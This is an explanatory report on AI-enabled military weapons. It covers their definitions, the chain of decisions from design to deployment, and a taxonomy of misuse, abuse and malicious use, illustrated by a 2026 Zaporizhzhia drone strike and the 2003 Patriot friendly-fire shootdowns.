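# Misuse, Abuse and Malicious Use of Military AI Weapons, and the Safeguards Against Each

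## What is an AI-enabled weapon system, and who decides how it is used?

An AI-enabled weapon system is a weapon, or the targeting software that directs one, in which a trained model helps find, identify, choose or attack targets. A trained model is software that engineers build by showing it many examples, such as labelled pictures of tanks, instead of writing every rule by hand. Armed forces put these models into drones, missiles and command software because a model can sort through more sensor data than a staff of analysts can, and a drone that carries one can keep working when the enemy jams its radio link.

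These weapons can also cause unlawful or unintended harm. Authorised people may make mistakes in using them (misuse), people in authority may knowingly use them for forbidden purposes (abuse), and hostile outsiders may steal, subvert or build them (malicious use). Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the weapons do and who makes decisions about them.

### Four kinds of system

Warships have carried highly automated air defences for decades. The Phalanx, a close-in weapon system on US Navy ships, is a radar-guided gun. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer uses the object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat, and in automatic mode the gun fires without waiting for the crew. The basic design works on fixed rules and needs no trained model, but it is still the best-understood case of a machine that fires without a fresh human decision. The International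 Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that militaries generally use such weapons only against military objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target, destroying itself. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, homes in on enemy radar emissions. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target without an operator, even where jamming has cut all radio contact. The description of the V2U as autonomous deserves some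 caution because it comes from Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is the side under attack.

Jamming has also led engineers to develop a more limited form of autonomy, known as "last mile" autonomy, in which a drone completes its attack after losing its radio link. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian operators flew small quadcopters against airfields deep inside Russia and picked the final target groups on their screens. Just Security reports that if a drone then lost its signal, its software could adjust its flight path, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, gives the example of TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer that sells last mile autonomy as an add-on module and advertises that it works against moving targets.

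A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions but does not fire weapons itself; people formally make the decision. The most widely reported example is Lavender, which the Israel Defense Forces use. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines patterns of phone calls, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Those with the highest scores become candidates for lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a person must approve every strike, and has played down the technology as something like a glorified Excel sheet.

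All four kinds are in use in 2026. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the Russian Lancet loitering munition, Lavender and the American command software Project Maven as deployed. Just Security reports that in the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon is fired. It is much harder to establish how often a weapon selects its own target without supervision, because a wreck looks the same either way. No report shows that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that does this, though US policy lets officials approve one.

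### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Engaging a target means applying force to it. A weapon meets this definition even if an operator is watching and could override it, so a Phalanx in automatic mode qualifies.

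The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

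The ICRC's definition is close to the American one, and the wording in a later position paper, ICRC (2026), is closer still. The ICRC also explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals, and a match with a generalised "target profile" triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Under this definition a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, but the US directive excludes mines. Neither definition depends on whether the weapon contains AI.

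Decision-support software falls outside both definitions, largely because each depends on whether a person intervenes between the activation of a weapon and the use of force. With Lavender, a person does intervene, at least formally, because an officer approves the target and a separate weapon strikes it. The ICRC explicitly excludes such tools from its paper. The US directive excludes them less directly, since it does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems. If targeting software is part of a weapon and cues or ranks targets for an operator, the weapon is only semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides what to attack.

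This leaves a gap, because the software stays outside the definition whether an officer studies its recommendation for an hour or approves it in seconds. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would drop autonomy as the threshold. They propose closer oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. The term "AI-enabled weapon system" is similarly broad and covers both Lavender and the V2U.

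The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also less clear than the wording suggests. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator carries out the entire strike mission. In a harder, hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. States also disagree about how much control humans should have over any of these weapons.

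### Three rules of international humanitarian law

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, govern almost every question about targeting. The summaries below follow the ICRC's account.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Soldiers who are surrendering, or who are too wounded or sick to fight, are also protected, so a person's status can change within seconds.

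Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to judge this beforehand, from what is reasonably foreseeable.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

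People have to apply all three rules, and an autonomous weapon changes when they do so. Whoever activates one has to judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, rather than judging a single chosen target before firing. How hard this is depends on the target. In the ICRC's examples, a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, while one that reacts to the utility trucks enemy soldiers have borrowed may well hit the same kind of truck full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC concludes that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

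### Who decides, from design to update

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that can select enemy armoured vehicles on its own. This example uses the Army because the Department of Defense directive is public and assigns most of the decisions to named offices.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, assesses the military requirement, and the Army designs the weapon, in practice with a contractor. Many later limits originate at this stage. The designers decide how large an area the munition may search and for how long, what the operator's screen shows, and how an operator switches the weapon off.

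Somebody must then choose the images from which the model learns what an armoured vehicle looks like. The directive doesn't assign that choice to any particular official, and in practice the developer makes it, though relevant personnel must be able to understand and audit the data sources. Outsiders rarely learn much about it. For instance, the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace has publicised that the algorithm in its Cheongeom anti-tank missile learned from more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary video speeds, and they question whether that is enough. The comparison is rough, because 800,000 varied stills would teach a model far more than a few hours of continuous film. Still, outsiders can judge little from the number of frames unless they also know which vehicles, landscapes and weather the frames contain.

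The Army runs the tests. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees testing during development. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons that office supervises have met them. Lawyers review whether using the weapon would be lawful, and a munition of this type also needs approval from three senior Pentagon officials, once before formal development and again before it reaches the troops.

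The individual services, here the Army, have so far largely handled purchasing themselves, but that may change. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Pentagon plans to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, with an initial capability by October 1, 2027. Its planners were due to discuss purchasing powers for the new command with Congress before the end of 2026. Suppliers may also try to set terms during purchasing. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

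Before the munition goes to a unit, the Army has to train the crews and certify that they can use it with appropriate judgement and within the law. The under secretary for personnel and readiness sets training policy. A combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of a region or a function such as special operations, then takes responsibility for deployment. That commander must use the weapon in line with its design, testing, crew training and approval. These define its approved conditions, meaning the targets, places, weather, communications and enemy behaviour for which officials have tested and cleared it.

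For the strike itself, a commander authorises the use of the munition and an operator activates it. The ICRC considers the attack to begin at activation, even if the munition circles for some time before it dives, because this is the last point at which a person can be sure of judging whether the attack is lawful. With drones like those Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb, the equivalent moment comes later, when the pilot picks the target on the screen. With a system like Lavender, it comes when an officer accepts or rejects a recommendation.

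After the first strike, engineers will want to change the software as the enemy adapts. The Army has to check and test each change. It also needs new approval from the senior officials if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved before. "Substantially" has no numerical threshold. Because the Army is responsible for submitting the weapon for review, it makes the first judgement about whether an update needs new approval, and a working group of Pentagon officials advises it on request.

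## What separates misuse, abuse and malicious use?

Most harmful uses of a weapon can be classified by whether the user has authority over it and whether they intend to break the rules. A person has authority if the state or armed force that owns the weapon has given them the right to launch it, order its use or change its software. The rules include international humanitarian law, human rights law, domestic law and the unit's orders.

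| | Means to break the rules | Does not mean to break them |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds authority over the weapon** | Abuse | Misuse |
| **Holds no authority over it** | Malicious use | Accident involving an outsider |

Misuse means using a weapon in a way or place it was not designed, tested or approved for, without intending to do anything forbidden. Accidents involving outsiders, such as a farmer whose plough sets off an unexploded munition, have little to do with AI. The farmer has no authority over the munition and means no harm.

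Both questions concern people, so investigators cannot use either one to identify a malfunction, in which the weapon fails while its crew is using it as designed and approved. To recognise a malfunction, they need the weapon's specification and test record.

### One munition, four cases

The loitering munition from the US Army example, which searches an area for enemy armoured vehicles, could end up in any of these situations. Suppose officials tested it and cleared it for use against tanks and armoured personnel carriers in open country in daylight.

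A crew under pressure sends an AI-guided munition into a town where enemy tanks have taken cover. Its model has never seen a refuse lorry half hidden behind a wall, so it classifies one as an armoured vehicle, and the munition dives. This is misuse, because the crew was entitled to launch the munition and wanted to hit tanks. The software may have performed no worse than it ever did. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that an algorithm can work very well within certain bounds but break down outside them. For example, a model that learned to recognise ships from thousands of images may still miss one when the weather changes.

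Suppose a commander orders the same munition used against protesters who have blocked a road with their cars, and has technicians load a new target profile so that it will attack them. This is abuse. The commander has authority over the munition, and it hits what the commander wants it to hit, so greater accuracy would increase the harm. If there is no armed conflict, international humanitarian law does not apply, but the order still breaks human rights law and domestic law.

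In the third case, a militia raids the depot, steals a crate of munitions and launches them at a government convoy. This is malicious use, whether or not the militia knows how the munitions are meant to be operated. A hacker who altered the target data of a munition the Army still held would also be engaging in malicious use.

Finally, a trained crew launches the munition in open country, in daylight, at a column of tanks. A control fin jams and the munition lands on a farmhouse. This is a malfunction, and software can malfunction too. Puscas describes how a neural network can come to rely on a spurious correlation, a link between two things that merely happen to occur together. In one of her examples, the navigation system of an uncrewed ground vehicle keeps encountering trees near warehouses and learns to depend on the association. A munition's model might likewise have learned that fresh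 tracks in mud mean a tank. If the resulting error occurs within the approved conditions, it is a malfunction, even though it began with a developer's choice of training images.

Malfunction and misuse are hard to tell apart when conditions change in flight. If fog rolls in ten minutes after launch, the munition is outside its approved conditions even though the crew launched it within them. Whether this counts as misuse depends largely on whether the crew had a forecast and whether they could still call the munition back.

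All four cases could cause the same damage. Investigators need flight logs, orders, test records and witnesses to tell them apart, and an enemy usually has none of these. Puscas imagines a surveillance drone that strays across a contested border at a time of high tension because its vision system fails over cluttered terrain. The neighbouring state may mistake the malfunction for a provocation or an attack and retaliate.

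### Where the vocabularies clash

Other writers use the same words with different meanings, and the biggest difference is over whether misuse is innocent.

Parasuraman and Riley set out the standard terms for research on how people work with machines in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which false alarms commonly cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine cannot do. This kind of abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

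They explain disuse by base rates, meaning how common the thing to be detected is. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a sensor and ten of them are tanks. Even an alarm that sounds for 99 per cent of tanks and only 1 per cent of other vehicles will sound about ten times for tanks and about a hundred times for everything else. About ten in eleven alarms will be false, so the crew will soon ignore them all.

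None of Parasuraman and Riley's terms involves an intent to harm. In their sense, a manager commits abuse by giving one officer 200 computer-generated targets to check in a shift because nobody worked out how long a check takes. Under the two tests of authority and intent, the manager has instead created the conditions for misuse. Overreliance fits the two tests better. If officials approve a targeting tool on the understanding that an officer will check each recommendation, an officer who accepts them all without checking is using it in a way they did not approve. Disuse has no category under the two tests, though it can also lead to deaths, for instance if a crew mutes a warning about nearby civilians because it has so often been wrong.

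*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) also treats misuse as inadvertent. One of its examples of poor partnership between people and machines is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Both the malfunction and the crew's failure to monitor the system contributed to the grounding, so an inquiry that stopped after finding one would have missed the other. The same can happen with weapons, so investigators should not assume that each incident belongs in only one category.

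Safety engineers use the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for use that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. This too is innocent, or at least not hostile, but the supplier shares responsibility for it with the crew. If the munition's designers could have guessed that tired crews would chase tanks into towns, they should have planned for it, perhaps with a map boundary in the software.

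Writing on AI policy often uses "misuse" to imply bad intent. In its 2025 yearbook, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes of people misusing generative AI tools in a passage that also covers malicious actors, cybercriminals and hackers. Diplomats have used the word both with and without that implication in a single document, the Blueprint for Action from the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of a series attended by states and other participants. The Blueprint, REAIM (2024), lists "potential misuse or malicious use" among possible sources of risk, as though the two were different. Three paragraphs later it calls for security measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring and misusing military AI, which sounds very much like malicious use. The Blueprint defines neither term, and the word "abuse" does not appear in it.

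REAIM's 2026 follow-up, the Pathways to Action, uses none of the three terms, although it covers much of the same conduct. It recommends limiting each system to the defined use cases for which it has passed testing, a limit close to the one a crew exceeds in misuse. It also recommends protection against data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from) by terrorist groups and others.

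Puscas's taxonomy for UNIDIR comes closest to a complete classification, but it uses different categories. One of its two clusters covers risks of the technology itself, including safety risks (unintended failures), cybersecurity risks (deliberate attacks on the system) and human-machine interaction risks (which arise from how people work with the system). The other covers risks to global security, namely miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. Safety risks overlap with malfunction, and also with misuse when a crew uses a brittle model beyond its limits. Cybersecurity risks cover one route to malicious use. Interaction risks are the closest match for misuse, and Puscas notes that such accidents and misuses can happen even when a system performs as intended. But she also writes about people misusing AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and elsewhere gives the development of fully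 autonomous weapons as an example of "(mis)use".

The commander who attacks protesters has no obvious place in Puscas's taxonomy, because the munition worked, nobody hacked it and its operators understood it. This is probably because the taxonomy is meant to prepare for confidence-building measures between states. Puscas therefore concentrates on what might start or worsen a war between states, and a government that attacks its own citizens may do neither.

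None of these texts defines misuse, abuse and malicious use together. A reader who meets "misuse" in a policy document has to work out from context whether the word refers to the actions of a careless operator or a terrorist.

### Recklessness, insiders and states that target civilians

The two tests give a clear answer only when the facts about authority and intent are clear. Recklessness makes intent less clear. A crew may know that nobody has cleared the munition for use in towns and launch it at one anyway, not wanting to kill civilians but accepting that they might.

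Investigators do not treat such conduct as an honest mistake. Human Rights Watch (2025) described Russian drone strikes on the city of Kherson, which killed dozens of civilians in 2024, as "apparently deliberate or reckless" and called them war crimes. *Out of Control* (Ottinetti, Morhoieva and colleagues, 2026) examines how knowledge can be inferred from the choice of weapon. Its main case is a Russian cruise missile that hit a pizza restaurant in Kramatorsk in June 2023, killing 13 people, two of them active servicemen. Russia claimed to have hit a temporary command post. The missile struck more than two hours after an informant's last known look at the restaurant, and during its estimated 9 to 15 minutes in flight the attackers could neither recheck the target nor call the missile back. Truth Hounds, the Ukrainian human rights group that investigated the strike, concluded that it was an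 indiscriminate attack and a war crime. In its view, choosing a warhead of about 500 kilograms to hit a temporary target in a crowded district was enough to show that the attackers knew excessive civilian harm was likely.

The case does not involve AI, but the argument applies to any weapon that nobody can stop during its final approach. If the attackers launch it before resolving serious doubts, the launch is evidence of what they were willing to accept.

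One workable test for classifying reckless conduct is whether better information would have changed the decision. Suppose a crew fires at tanks in a town, using a weapon whose model was never trained on towns. If the crew would have held fire had they known this, the strike was misuse. If they knew and launched anyway, it belongs with abuse, because another briefing would have told them nothing new. The fit is imperfect because the crew's purpose, destroying tanks, was lawful. Some cases will also be disputed, such as a crew that knew the weapon was restricted in towns but sincerely thought the restriction overcautious.

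The authority test is harder to apply to an insider who works for the enemy. For example, a technician with full access to the munition's software might change its target profile in return for money from a foreign intelligence service. The technician formally holds authority, which suggests abuse, but it makes more sense to call this malicious use because the foreign service is acting through the technician's access. The technician's superiors are also victims of the plot and have reason to uncover it, whereas in a case of abuse the superiors may have given the order. A soldier who fires the same munition at a personal enemy, with no foreign service involved, commits abuse.

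A state can authorize a weapon built to attack civilians. Its ministry pays for the design, its generals approve it, and the approved conditions of use may include a crowded market. An attack there would comply with the state's own rules, so the rules in the second test have to include international law as well as national orders. By that standard the attack is abuse, and the abuse began when somebody wrote the weapon's specification.

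Armed groups are harder to classify, because civil wars are often fought over who holds "rightful" authority. A rebel army with uniforms, commanders and drones may regard itself as the lawful government, while its enemies will call any use of those drones malicious. For prevention, it matters more whether the group has a chain of command that will discipline its members. If so, some of the restraints on abuse may work; otherwise, outsiders can only try to keep the group from getting the weapons.

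### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). That evening, when officials had counted two dead, Shpodareva's *Russian drone strike on Zaporizhzhia gas station kills two, injures nine* (2026) reported that an eight-year-old boy was among the injured.

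The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on August 24, relying on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same type, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) summarises the findings. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition software. The module from the July 6 drone was unencrypted, so experts could examine the terrain images it used to navigate, and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise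 and attack.

From this, investigators worked out that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would look for a suitable object, such as a propane tank, and steer into it. Instead, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

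The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, but it comes from one side. A missing antenna and radio silence could also fit a drone that flies to preset coordinates, so the conclusion depends heavily on the code. Only Ukraine's experts are known to have studied that code. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other drones with the same module, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

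Several headlines called the drone "fully autonomous", which is also debatable. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Yet a person chose the station, and the US directive does not settle how large a single target can be. If the station was the target, the software only had to pick an aim point and the weapon might count as semi-autonomous under the directive, but if each tank was a target, the software made the selection.

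Nothing suggests malicious use, since Russian forces were using their own drone. Which of the other categories applies depends on what the people who launched it knew and wanted, and the wreckage is only partial evidence of that. If the Ukrainian experts are right, it shows that someone aimed the drone at a petrol station and that someone else had earlier trained the software to look for the objects most likely to explode there. Both acts were deliberate, but they do not prove that the attackers knew the target was unlawful. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective if it fuels an army. The published accounts do not say whether Ukrainian forces used this one or whether the Russians believed they did. Training the software to find propane tanks does not prove an intent to hit civilian sites either, because military bases also have them.

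Other strikes on petrol stations make an isolated error less likely. UNN's *Russians have been attacking gas stations in Zaporizhzhia since morning* reported strikes on more than one station in the city on the day of the attack. Three days later, a drone hit another station and killed one person, according to UNN's *The Russian army attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia*. The repetition suggests a decision to attack petrol stations but does not show the reason for it, and the two reports do not establish that the other drones selected their own targets.

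If the attackers knew that the station served only civilians, the strike was abuse even though the drone hit the wall, because the drone failed during an unlawful attack. If they honestly believed that the station supplied the army, they would still have to explain why they sent an experimental drone over an apartment building. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so the attackers may have been using an inhabited city as a test range. That would be misuse if they did not understand how badly the drone might navigate there, and recklessness if they did. Malfunction alone is the hardest explanation to defend, because it would require evidence that Russia had tested and cleared the drone for flight among tall buildings.

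Strikes by remotely piloted drones usually leave better evidence of intent. Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch said that in earlier attacks by piloted drones, the cameras left little doubt about the operators' intent (JURIST, *Russia drone attacks against civilians violate international law, rights group says*, 2025). T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* makes a similar point about first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera feed. The footage can help establish what the operator knew and which target the operator selected. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia had a camera but no link through which anyone could watch, so prosecutors would have to look for intent earlier, in the training images, the list of target classes, the programmed route and the launch order. Ukraine says it has some of the first three, but the launch order, if anyone wrote it down, is in Russia.

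### Why the category matters

The right safeguard depends on which account of Zaporizhzhia is true. If the attackers overestimated an immature drone, then trials over built-up ground, a ban on flights near housing and better-trained crews might have saved three lives. If they meant to hit civilians, these measures would not have helped, because a better-tested drone would have cleared the apartment building and reached the propane tanks, possibly killing more people. Only people who could refuse, overrule or punish the order would have made a difference. Command responsibility, which can make commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes, exists partly for that purpose. If a militia had stolen the drone, neither training nor military courts would have been much use, and investigators would have needed to look first at the depot's locks and the software's access codes.

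A safeguard against one danger can weaken the defence against another. A radio link that lets a commander call off a mistaken strike also gives a hacker something to attack. Encryption is a sensible precaution against thieves, but the experts in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code because its module was unencrypted. Encryption might have kept them from reading the best available evidence of what the drone's makers intended it to attack.

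## Why do well-meaning operators misuse these weapons?

Well-meaning operators usually misuse these weapons in one of four ways. They trust the machine's output too much, lose track of what the machine is doing, use it outside its approved conditions, or approve its recommendations too quickly to check them. Several of these failures can combine, as they did in 2003 when US Army missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft.

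### Four routes to misuse

Overreliance tends to develop when a tool has worked well. Suppose an officer checks each recommendation from a targeting tool against other intelligence. The tool is right for weeks, so the officer checks less carefully, and then hardly at all. When the tool makes a mistake, evidence of the error may be on the next screen, but the officer doesn't look, or looks and assumes the tool must be right.

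Well-meaning operators may misuse these weapons because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. Errors of commission occur when a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission when a person fails to act because no alarm sounded. Knowing the technology well offers little protection. The report gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted driving past exits while immersed in emails or calls.

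Mode confusion can occur when the same action has different effects in different modes. For example, a crew might put a weapon into automatic mode, and during an attack somebody might give an order that would have been harmless in manual mode. People can also lose track of what is happening when a machine returns control to them. In 2009, ice caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to switch off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, amid many alerts, did not recognise the stall before they crashed.

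An operator can take a weapon outside its approved conditions through an ordinary tactical decision, such as following enemy tanks into a town. Nothing on the ground marks the limits, and the operator's screen may look the same beyond them, even if the model is much less reliable there. An army can also cross the limits gradually, by buying a weapon to meet one threat, adapting it to a second, and then using it in a war where the surroundings are different again.

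Approval becomes a formality when recommendations arrive faster than people can check them. Commanders want more targets and the software supplies them, while the number of reviewing officers stays the same. Each check gets shorter, until the officer can still reject a target but has time to confirm little more than that the software recommended it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its computer classifies each object the radar detects and shows the crew the result as an icon. The system also sends out a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. The version in Iraq in 2003 classified objects by rules that engineers had programmed, but its crews, like users of newer systems, had to decide whether to believe the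 computer's label.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot has two main firing modes. An operator must authorise the launch in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired and hit the Tornado, killing its pilot and navigator.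 *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds, possibly because Hawley was measuring a different interval.

The battery's crew had few ways to check the label. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. A second, encrypted mode was working at the battery, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault. The cause was most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the aircrew did not know that they looked like an enemy.

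The crew could have waited, and the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which the board named as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which engineers had made broad enough to cover models from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

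After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at each target before anything fired. By Hawley's account, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile over central Iraq, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

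The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command gave a different account. Two batteries, one after the other, mistook the jet itself for a missile, each report made the other more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. On this account several people wrongly decided to fire, whereas on Hawley's nobody decided to, because the director had forgotten or never knew what "ready" would do in that mode. The full inquiry reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even on Central Command's account, the batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both were using the same kind of radar and software.

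The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the missile after launch, which Hawley thought was unfair. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts could be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

### What Hawley blamed

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the human side of the shootdowns. Major General Michael Vane requested the study, asking how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

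Hawley traced the misuse of Patriot back decades. Its automatic mode was based on the logic of Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operated lower down, among friendly aircraft. The Army first fielded it in 1984 with official guidance not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which were too fast to engage manually. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, then assigned less experienced crews to it and gave them less training.

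By 2003, Patriot crews knew their drills but had little practice in judging doubtful cases. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army conceded in a briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley adds that earlier trials had revealed errors in classifying targets, which the Army neither fully fixed nor taught crews about.

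Hawley is not neutral, because he warned against relying on the automatic mode in 1992 and the Army ignored him. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq. It also blamed poor IFF performance and weak links between air defence units. Better training would not have fixed those faults, and a working transponder would have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had trusted the computer completely.

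The shootdowns fit the category of misuse only loosely, and the misuse was more the Army's than the crews'. Without intending any harm, the Army used a way of operating in a setting it was not designed for. The crew that shot down the Tornado followed the rules it had, and equipment faults contributed to both accidents. Part of what the Army did was also abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, which covers careless automation.

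The Army changed its procedures and training afterwards, with mixed results. When it tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent".

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which cruisers and destroyers carry, has very similar capabilities. It detects and tracks airborne threats and can launch missiles without human input if its crew sets it to do so. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services ran these systems to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the technology.

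Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy favored human decisions. Several sailors, officers and enlisted, work on identifying an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that the IFF equipment might be faulty. But the same passage required them to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came, a rule that would not have saved the Tornado.

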